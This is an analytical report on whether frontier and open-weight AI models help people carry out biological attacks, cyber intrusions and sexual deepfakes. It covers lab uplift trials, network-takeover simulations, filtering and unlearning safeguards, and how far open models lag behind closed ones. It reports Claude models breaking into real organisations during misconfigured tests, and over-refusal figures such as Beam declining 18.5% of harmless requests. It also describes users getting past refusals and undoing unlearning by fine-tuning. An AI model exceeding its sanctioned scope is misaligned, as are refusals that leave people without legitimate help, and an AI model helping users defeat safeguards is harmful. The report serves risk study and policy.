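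Too few people succeeded in the trial to show whether the AI was useful. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances by three quarters or multiplying them by 2.6. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group to succeed. At the actual rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's own paper on the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

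Hong and colleagues had more successes to compare on single tasks. In the AI group, 68.8% completed the cell-growing task, against 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller stages they tracked. In an analysis they added afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably helped a little, and a very large effect looks unlikely for those models and those users.

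Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the group with AI access considered AI less helpful in week eight than in week two.

The trial was easier than a real attack in that participants were given a stocked laboratory, so they never had to buy materials or set anything up, and they did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. It was harder in that they had only eight weeks of half-days, while an attacker could take a year. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

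Before the results came out, experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it, so they overestimated both the beginners and the models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they also thought that if a future trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Presumably they predicted less than a fivefold increase because laboratory work is only part of an attack, and because many possible outbreaks wouldn't involve beginners.

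### Bad advice or clumsy hands

One explanation for the trial's result is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to put in writing. If this is what beginners lack, a better chatbot won't help them much.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested that explanation against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Their analysis was a joint project of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They focused on the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection before assembling them. In the AI group, 60 people had requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 as having chosen correctly. Only 12 finished the task, so the others appeared to have failed at the lab work.

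But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41%, compared with 21% of the 56.

The 41% may overstate how well the average beginner would do, because the people who chose correctly could also have been the most capable at the bench. Still, some participants had clearly failed before hands-on skill mattered, and the models had often given them wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They think a trial with newer models could show more uplift.

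Such a trial takes a long time, though. The original took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems and employs one of the trial's senior authors. By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, developers had released newer models than the ones the participants used. METR thinks researchers can now run these trials faster, and says they cost about as much as some written tests of biological knowledge.

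SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also dispute how much protection tacit knowledge provides. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that people use the term for skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They claim the simplest routes to biological misuse need only the basic skills. As evidence that these skills are attainable, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students a year who enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems.

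Most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory, so they are imperfect evidence about a person working alone in secret. The trial is a better test, and it supports Jia and colleagues on one point. Researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the beginners did it without a mentor or AI. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks, even with the laboratory provided.

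### What developers report about biology

When developers release a major model, they publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what risks they found. Anthropic's 2026 cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In June, the company said it was treating Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model didn't reach CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

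Treating a model as having CB-1 capabilities is partly a precaution. The threshold covers significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. However, the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, would give only limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to make them. It was less sure how much the model could speed up people who already have expertise.

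So the more confident warning in these documents is about people with money and training. A state programme or a well-equipped group has already completed the steps that stop beginners, such as obtaining a laboratory and learning to use it, so it can use good advice immediately. According to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, told the Guardian that AI here amplifies existing expertise but doesn't remove the need for it. Deepfake tools, by contrast, mostly helped people without skills, since someone good with Photoshop could already make a fake nude.

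These are Anthropic's judgments about its own models, which it has some reason to make look safe and some reason to make look powerful. Outsiders can't repeat most of the tests. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, knew of no new automated CB-2 test since May 2026. It urged the company to develop tests with third parties and commission independent risk assessments.

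*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that many tasks in the standard tests no longer provide any information about what new models can do. Recent gains have been mostly on difficult tasks that in theory matter for real-world risk. But the trial showed that a model's test scores can be far from what a beginner achieves with it, and nobody has published a similar laboratory trial with experts.

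Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked because, it said, sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Such a block is a heavy burden on biologists, and only a company that controls access to its model can impose one.

There are also a few reports of attempted misuse. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which researchers outside the United States had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons, and said it had banned the accounts. In one case, researchers planned experiments on adapting a bird flu virus to spread more easily among mammals. Digi24 notes that legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, though some of the users got round the restrictions after Claude blocked their first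 requests. Indian police also investigated an alleged plot in 2025 in which a doctor and others had used chatbots to learn about the poison ricin. It isn't clear that the answers helped them.

None of these cases shows that AI helped someone complete every step of an attack. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, an opinion piece with an otherwise worried tone, says there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen.

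### Simulated and real intrusions

In cybersecurity, the change since 2024 is much easier to see. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, starting with looking around the network, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model than Mythos 5, was the first to finish the simulation, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At that point no model had completed the institute's other simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. By May 2026, Mythos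 Preview had completed both simulations, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 means very little. The difference between a model that sometimes takes over the whole network and one that never does is more informative.

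The models also started with access to the network, according to Help Net Security, so the simulation left out the problem of getting in. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* includes the institute's statement that it had explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack and had given it network access to do so. A simulated takeover also doesn't show whether a real company's security staff would have noticed the attack and stopped it.

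An attacker doesn't need a model that succeeds every time. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, three independent attempts give a 66% chance of at least one success, and ten give 97%. Attempts against a single company wouldn't be independent, since its staff might react to the first one, but a cyber attacker who doesn't care which company they break into can move on to another. A biological attacker who fails, by contrast, loses weeks of work and has to replace the materials.

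A trial with human participants looks more reassuring. The same institute commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps people who aren't expert hackers, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them using AI, attempted three simulated attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 points for people with a technical background, but the estimates generally weren't statistically significant. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

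AI helped the novices most with the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as a boost to the novices' basic skills or motivation, which got them started but didn't make them much better at the rest. Refusals slowed participants down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Someone who had removed the safeguards from an open-weight model would have avoided most of that delay.

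The RAND trial and the institute's simulations differ in two ways, so we can't tell exactly why the simulations look so much more alarming. People in the trial used older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. They also had to ask for advice and carry it out themselves, whereas Mythos Preview carried out the attack in the simulations. If the second difference matters more, trials of chatbots as advisers will understate the danger, because a beginner who can hand over the whole job doesn't need to learn how to do it.

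Attackers have already tried using a model to carry out much of an attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. According to Anthropic, whose account is the only one we have, the model did most of the work, and people stepped in at a few decision points. Some of its output was made up, including passwords that didn't work. The case involves a capable group working faster rather than a beginner gaining a new ability.

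Models have also reached real networks without anyone intending harm. Anthropic's September 2026 system card refers to recent disclosures about how its models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency had reported in July that Claude models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. These break-ins show that the models' abilities aren't confined to simulations. Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.1, the strongest at cyber tasks of any models it has released.

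The low rating that Kapoor and colleagues gave in 2024 therefore needs some revision. They rated only how much open models added to the search for software flaws, while most of the new results come from closed models. But they reasoned partly that attackers already had tools that did much the same thing, and no fuzzing tool could carry out a 32-step network takeover by itself. How much open models add now depends on how far they lag behind closed ones. Their argument about defenders holds up better, because a company can have a model attack its own network first and fix whatever it finds, if the company has access to a good enough model and someone to make the fixes.

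### Which steps AI can remove

The more steps there are between a model's output and the harm, the more chances defenders have to intervene. A supplier might refuse to make a piece of DNA for a customer who can't explain what it is for, or a company's security staff might cut off an intruder partway through an attack. Either would work whichever model the attacker had used, with or without safeguards. Generating a sexual deepfake and sharing it have no comparable stage between them, which is one reason deepfake policy has had to concentrate on the tools and on the platforms where people post the images.

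But this chain can change. According to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, AI agents can increasingly run some biological design software themselves, while older models could only explain how to use it. This makes the software available to people who couldn't have operated it before, and lets experts test many more designs. GovAI also thinks laboratory work may become automated, which would make an attacker's lack of hands-on skill matter less.

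Automation could also create a new place to intervene. Someone who pays a company to do laboratory work with its robots has to send instructions that the company's staff can read, whereas someone who does the work themselves may never need to explain it to anyone. Whether automation makes an attack harder or easier depends on whether the company checks those instructions. If individuals could afford their own robots, this opportunity to intervene would disappear.

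For now, a biological attacker has to obtain physical equipment and materials. Experts in the Lianhe Zaobao article say these cost tens of thousands of dollars and that the work takes real skill. Better advice provides none of this, though it does reduce how much a novice wastes on the wrong materials, a mistake many participants in the trial made. These requirements provide hardly any protection against a state laboratory that already has the equipment and staff.

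An intrusion requires no such physical steps, so a model that can operate a computer can in principle carry out all of it. Cyberattacks are therefore becoming more like deepfakes, where the user has to do little more than ask for the harmful output. But a company can patch its software and monitor its network before anyone attacks, while the classmate shown in a fake nude can do almost nothing to stop someone from making it.

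## Restricting what an open model can do

Developers can limit what an image generator produces. If they publish the weights, they have to build in those limits before release, and the limits only help if they still work after users modify the model.

### Filters, training data and unlearning

The simplest restriction is an output filter, a separate program that checks what the model produces and blocks it if, for example, it contains nudity. People who download the model can switch the filter off, as they could with Stable Diffusion's. The filter is still useful on a website that runs an open model for its customers, because they can't edit the site's code.

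A developer can instead remove the dangerous material from the training data. The model then never learns it, so anyone who wants the missing ability has to train it in, which takes suitable data, computing power and some skill. But the developer has to decide what to remove before training starts, and train a new model if it gets this wrong.

Removing an ability after training, which researchers call unlearning, is cheaper than keeping a model from learning it. They train the finished model further so that it does badly on the unwanted material but keeps its other abilities. However, much of the unwanted knowledge seems to remain in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo these methods in language models with at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights after a batch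 of examples. Some methods for image models do better, and Kamachee and colleagues cite one that resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images. But the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) concludes that nobody can yet certify that a method has removed knowledge rather than concealed it.

The refusals built into most chatbots are even shallower. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for policymakers, explains that the developer leaves the knowledge in the weights and trains the model not to use it. People have already shared versions of open models with the refusals removed. Someone who removes them only because they are annoying also unlocks the answers on every other subject, including biology.

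### Stable Diffusion with and without sexual images

The best evidence that filtering training data affects real misuse comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI filtered out adult content for the second generation but appears to have trained on it again for the third, SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues counted the variants of each generation that users had shared on Civitai.

| Model | Released | Sexual images in the training data | Variants tagged as sexual | Sexual variants for each non-sexual one |
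|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | August to October 2022 | Yes | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | From November 2022 | Filtered | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | July 2023 | Apparently yes | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Images show the same pattern. Three searches for sexual images returned more than 179,000 results for 1.x and 300,000 for SDXL, but only 128 for 2.x.

Users disliked the filtering. One wrote on Reddit that people had abandoned 2.0 because it couldn't generate sexual content, and another complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists. Kamachee and colleagues say SDXL followed this backlash, though Stability AI's technical report on SDXL didn't discuss sexual content in the training data.

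They also acknowledge that changes in the models' architecture or in the community's preferences may explain part of the difference. The ratios in the table imply about 76,000 non-sexual variants of 1.x and only about 930 of 2.x, which suggests that these changes matter a lot. Non-sexual variants fell by a factor of about 80, while sexual ones fell by a factor of 200. Hobbyists mostly stopped using the model for anything, and among those who stayed, the ratio of sexual to non-sexual variants fell by more than half.

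The filter may well have caused many of those users to leave. If so, it reduced misuse largely by making the model unpopular. That is an awkward way for a safeguard to work, because users could go back to 1.x and the developer had a reason to drop the filter from its next model. It also supports laws that expect safeguards from every developer, such as the one in Arkansas. The counts don't show whether people made fewer deepfakes overall while 2.x was the newest version. They also include all sexual content, most of which may not depict a real person.

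A filter can also fail. Alibaba reported that it had filtered inappropriate content from the training data of Wan 2.1, an open video generator. When Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and an archive of it for variants of ten popular open video generators, 62% of the sexual variants they found were of Wan models. Alibaba's technical report described the filtering in one sentence, and the company didn't reply to the researchers' questions, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or users later trained the model to produce sexual content.

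Most developers don't report even that much. Of the ten, only Alibaba and CogVideoX's developers said they had filtered sexual content, the latter by email. None mentioned unlearning, and none reported testing what its model could do after someone fine-tuned it for abuse. Many of these safeguards have no record of failure in open video models because few developers seem to have tried them.

### "The cat is out of the bag"

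One objection to restricting new open models is that it's too late. Anyone who wants to make sexual deepfakes can already download a model that does it, so filtering the next one would inconvenience its honest users without stopping anyone. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument.

They reply that most people don't look very hard for alternatives. Besides the piracy study on removed search links, they cite one which found that just ranking piracy sites lower moved people towards legal ones, even though a slightly longer search would still have turned up the pirated copies. This supports the general point about friction, but the effect may not be the same size for deepfakes, because someone who gives up on a pirated film can buy it, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute.

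The events at X in early 2026 are closer to the case at hand. Open models had been available for more than three years, but when Grok began editing photographs this way inside a large social network, users produced thousands of sexualised images an hour. Many of them had presumably never gone to the trouble of finding a nudify site, let alone installing Stable Diffusion, which would explain why one more tool made a difference.

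X changed more than ease of use. It also supplied the photographs and an audience, and its users may have thought a feature from a major company was acceptable to use. But these other changes are also reasons to expect safeguards on popular products to reduce abuse, even while worse products exist.

Another part of the reply is that the effects of a release can outlast attempts to correct it. LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train Stable Diffusion, came out in March 2022. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in it in December 2023, and its maintainers released a cleaned version in August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, and people still use some of them. Kamachee and colleagues argue that an early release without safeguards also creates a community whose members help one another get around the safeguards on later models.

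The popularity of SDXL also suggests that restricting new models can be useful even when old ones remain available. Users already had tens of thousands of sexual variants of 1.x, and still made 19,015 more for SDXL. People want better tools, so a filter on a new model can deny them an improvement even if they keep the old one.

That point is stronger for capabilities that could help someone carry out a serious attack. Restricting a model that could guide someone through a difficult experiment can still be useful even if an open model can already explain basic virology. The objection that restrictions are pointless applies only once a model with the dangerous ability is public, and for the most dangerous abilities that may not have happened yet.

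### Who gives up

Friction mainly deters casual misusers, so its value depends on how much of the harm they cause. Suppose 10,000 people would each make a fake nude of one person they know, and a restriction causes 95% of them to give up. That spares 9,500 people. The 500 who persist may be more skilled and malicious, and some will make more than one fake, but they would have to average 20 victims each to bring the total back to 10,000.

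Suppose that 100 people want to carry out a mass-casualty attack. Ninety-five are beginners, each with a one in 10,000 chance of success, and the other five are skilled, each with a 2% chance. The beginners account for 0.0095 expected successful attacks and the skilled attackers for 0.1. A restriction that stops every beginner and none of the skilled attackers eliminates 95% of attempts, but it reduces the expected number of successful attacks by less than 9%.

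These numbers are made up, and a different assumption can reverse the conclusion. If an unrestricted model raised each beginner's chance of success to 1%, the beginners would account for 0.95 expected attacks, and stopping them would prevent about 90% of the total. So the value of a restriction depends on how much the model helps people who couldn't get round it themselves. The Boston laboratory trial found that mid-2025 models probably helped beginners only a little, but restrictions that stop only beginners will become more valuable if later models help them much more.

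Getting around a restriction also takes different skills from carrying out an attack. A trained microbiologist may not know how to fine-tune a model. Friction is therefore more useful than the example suggests, since it may stop some people who have other dangerous skills. AI agents will probably weaken this barrier, because fine-tuning is the kind of software task that developers are training them to do.

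Sharing also weakens these restrictions. Once one person restores an ability and shares the file, everyone else only needs to find it. Demand for sexual images supports a large community that does this work openly. Dangerous biology has no obvious equivalent, although a state or a well-funded group could do the work privately.

### Leaving biology out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a developer could leave dangerous biology out of an open language model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch on different versions of the same data. To decide what to remove, they had another language model list key terms from 24,453 documents about biology with possible weapons applications, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of those terms.

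The strictest filter removed every match, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. Many of these were harmless, so for the last stage of training the researchers also tried a more selective filter, which kept the matches that a small classifier labeled safe. This roughly halved the share of documents removed at that stage. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

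The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones, rather than on how to make a weapon. Someone can score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version that didn't show the choices, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop.

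The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the kind of text they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models still did markedly worse than the unfiltered one. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a kind of unlearning that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful examples. Filtering therefore has an advantage for open models, which thousands of people will fine-tune for innocent purposes, because a filtered model learns dangerous biology only if someone sets out to teach it.

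We can draw only limited conclusions from these results because the models were small and deliberately undertrained, and a quiz tests knowledge of facts rather than the ability to plan an experiment. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, such as a pasted scientific abstract. Circuit breaking helped with this, but none of the safeguards, alone or together, withstood every combination of attacks.

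An expert can find and recognise a relevant paper, paste its abstract into the model, and use the model to reason about it. A beginner is less likely to know what to look for. Data filtering therefore mainly withholds help from people who don't already have the knowledge, while developers' more confident warnings are about people with training and money.

O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run several thousand. They put more hope in the difficulty of getting good data, since building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and assembling genuinely dangerous material might require rarer expertise. This seems plausible for unwritten laboratory know-how, but less so for facts in published papers.

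They also tried training the models on false information about biology, expecting that a misinformed model would be harder to correct than one that lacked the knowledge. It didn't work, and the models' scores on the test often went up. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology made the models better at guessing.

Later work has produced a more promising addition to filtering. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered the training data and also interrupted training at intervals to push the model away from the unwanted subject, using medical research papers as a stand-in for dangerous material. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering becomes more effective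 as models get larger, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are much larger than the ones in these experiments.

### Models of DNA and proteins

Some biology models learn from genetic or protein sequences rather than text. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein or to design new proteins. Developers typically release these models with open weights, but a few have excluded data on viruses from training. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The training data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, left out many viral proteins.

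To measure the effect of such an exclusion, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The exclusion made the models worse at several prediction tasks on viral proteins and left most of their performance on other proteins intact. As with language models, the effect grew with size. Predictions about mutations improved from the smallest model to the largest, but the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, compared with 99% as much on other proteins.

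Further training has since reversed such exclusions, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

The tests measured how well the models predicted properties of viral proteins, and there is no benchmark yet for translating those scores into a risk to the public. But excluding the viral data hardly affected the models' usefulness for other work, such as studying human enzymes, so a developer loses little by leaving it out even if the protection is modest.

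### Why hacking is harder to leave out

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that other researchers who filtered toxic text out of training data got models that were no safer, and sometimes less safe. They suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge found in only a small share of the training documents, but not general tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

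Dangerous biology relies mostly on precise knowledge, while hacking relies largely on general programming skill. If a developer deleted every hacking tutorial from the training data, the model would still learn from ordinary bug reports what programming mistakes look like, and from ordinary code how to write a program that sends requests to a server and reads the replies. Finding a security flaw largely means reading code carefully and noticing what its author overlooked, which programmers also do to fix flaws. To keep a model from learning this, the developer would have to remove so much software from the training data that the model could no longer program.

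*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) lists offensive cyber abilities next to their defensive counterparts, and the two columns look very similar. Attackers and defenders both research the target's systems, which defenders have to do to know what needs protecting. Both also write and automate tools, attackers for breaking in and defenders for security testing.

Harmful and harmless computing knowledge overlap, which makes it hard to draw a line between them. Researchers use the cyber section of WMDP to check whether a model has unlearned hazardous knowledge. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a review of 128 of its questions, of which the researchers thought 20 didn't test anything dangerous. One asked which command changes a file's permissions and another asked how to compress a file, so a model that had unlearned the answers would be less useful for ordinary command-line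 work.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a similar problem with a method that marks hazardous documents during training instead of deleting them. For biology, general encyclopedia text was enough to preserve the model's other abilities. For cybersecurity, the method also needed harmless security material, because otherwise the model tended to refuse legitimate questions.

However, researchers can make a model fail a test about hacking without making it fail one about computer science. The unlearning method introduced in *AGT^AO* (2026) left a model's computer science score at 51, compared with 50 before unlearning, while an earlier method reduced it to 15. This is far from showing that a model can stay good at programming and become bad at finding flaws. Rathi and Radford make a related point about filters in general, which select text on a dangerous subject when the aim is to remove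 whatever improves a dangerous ability.

Developers also have strong commercial reasons to improve these abilities. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters that the company optimised for coding and agentic work, with dedicated training in software engineering and command-line use. Reflection AI filtered sexual content out of the training data, which has almost no effect on a coding model's usefulness. It couldn't have filtered out software without undermining the coding ability it wanted to build.

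Beam is trained to refuse harmful requests. In the company's tests, it refused or steered away from 88.9% of them, but it also failed to comply with 18.5% of harmless requests. Refusals like these may deter casual criminals, which has some use against everyday cybercrime because there are many attackers and most do limited damage. An open model's refusals are close to useless against a group trying to shut down a power grid, since the group needs only one member who can remove them.

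Unlike Reflection AI, a company with a closed model can keep the hacking ability in the model and choose who gets to use it. For example, it can give security teams access before the public, the kind of arrangement *Asymmetry by Design* recommends. This gives defenders an advantage until someone releases an open model that is just as good.

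## The time between a closed capability and an open copy

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have before open models catch up. The buffer begins when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when those abilities are widely available.

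### Why copies get cheaper

Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but once someone has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Later developers have better methods and cheaper chips, they know the goal is achievable, and they can often train their own model on a stronger one's answers. Suppose a model that can guide a novice through an attack costs $100 million to train, and the cost falls by two thirds a year. Someone could train an equally capable model for about $11 million after two years and $1.2 million after four.

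Toner concludes that a government's chances depend on what it wants to restrict. It can find out who is building the most powerful system by watching the few companies with enormous data centres. But to keep a particular ability from terrorists, such as help with hacking the power grid, it has to watch more people every year. She compares this to a world in which bomb-makers needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up scrutinising anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

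Running a model gets cheaper too. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, models that fit on a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models of the day within a year. A criminal group that can rent servers can run a large open model as soon as it comes out, without waiting for a smaller one. Stable Diffusion ran on a gaming PC from the start, so hobbyists could use it at the same time as everyone else.

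### When a late defence still helps

A defence is ready in time only if people can deploy it before the buffer ends. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying an open release, and researchers can lengthen it by noticing earlier that a capability is coming. This is one reason Toner welcomes trials of how much models help people make biological weapons.

For sexual deepfakes, the buffer lasted four months, from OpenAI's preview of DALL-E 2 in April 2022 to the release of Stable Diffusion in August. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the federal law against publishing nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), became law in May 2025, about 33 months after Stable Diffusion's release. Even a three-year buffer would have ended in April 2025, before the act became law, and the act gave platforms another year to set up takedown systems.

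The law could still help because the harm built up one victim at a time. Suppose 1,000 people a month become victims and a law would spare a third of them. If it comes 33 months late, 11,000 people become victims whom an earlier law would have spared, but the law still spares about 333 people every month after that. The early cases also helped get the law passed. Elliston Berry, the teenager whose classmate made fake nudes of her, campaigned for it.

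Suppose instead that an open model creates a 0.2% chance each month of an attack that kills a million people. Each month of delay then adds 2,000 expected deaths, so expected harm builds up steadily here too. With deepfakes, legislators saw a growing number of victims while much of the harm still lay ahead. In this example, though, there is about a 94% chance that they see no attack for 33 months and a 6% chance that they see a catastrophe.

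### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it measured how far back it had to go to find a date when the best model of any kind wasn't clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025. This test was generous to open models, which counted as having caught up if they came out ahead in just 5% of simulated reruns of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the gap was six months.

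Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some of the difference may come from outside hosting companies that run open models badly. Companies also keep some of their best closed models unreleased, which makes the true gap longer but gives defenders more time only if the companies tell them what those models can do.

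*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute, measured the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had taken over. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On the network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. So the institute put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

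That range describes the best open model better than it describes open models in general. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best closed models even when it was released. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. It also can't tell from them whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep a long plan going. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so they may be slightly more capable than they looked.

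The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker who can make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus may accept a weaker model if it has some chance of succeeding.

Other estimates fall in roughly the same range. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models and had earlier assessed DeepSeek's models. Lyptus Research estimated the lag in hacking ability, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The newest figure is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch in October 2026.

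| Estimate | Open model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best one available each day | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
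| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models in general | Cyber | About 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ too much for these figures to show whether the gap grew between July and October, but it might have. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly measure the ability to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. A jump like that leaves open models further behind until one of them makes the same jump, and AISI said its July figure couldn't be used to predict when that would happen.

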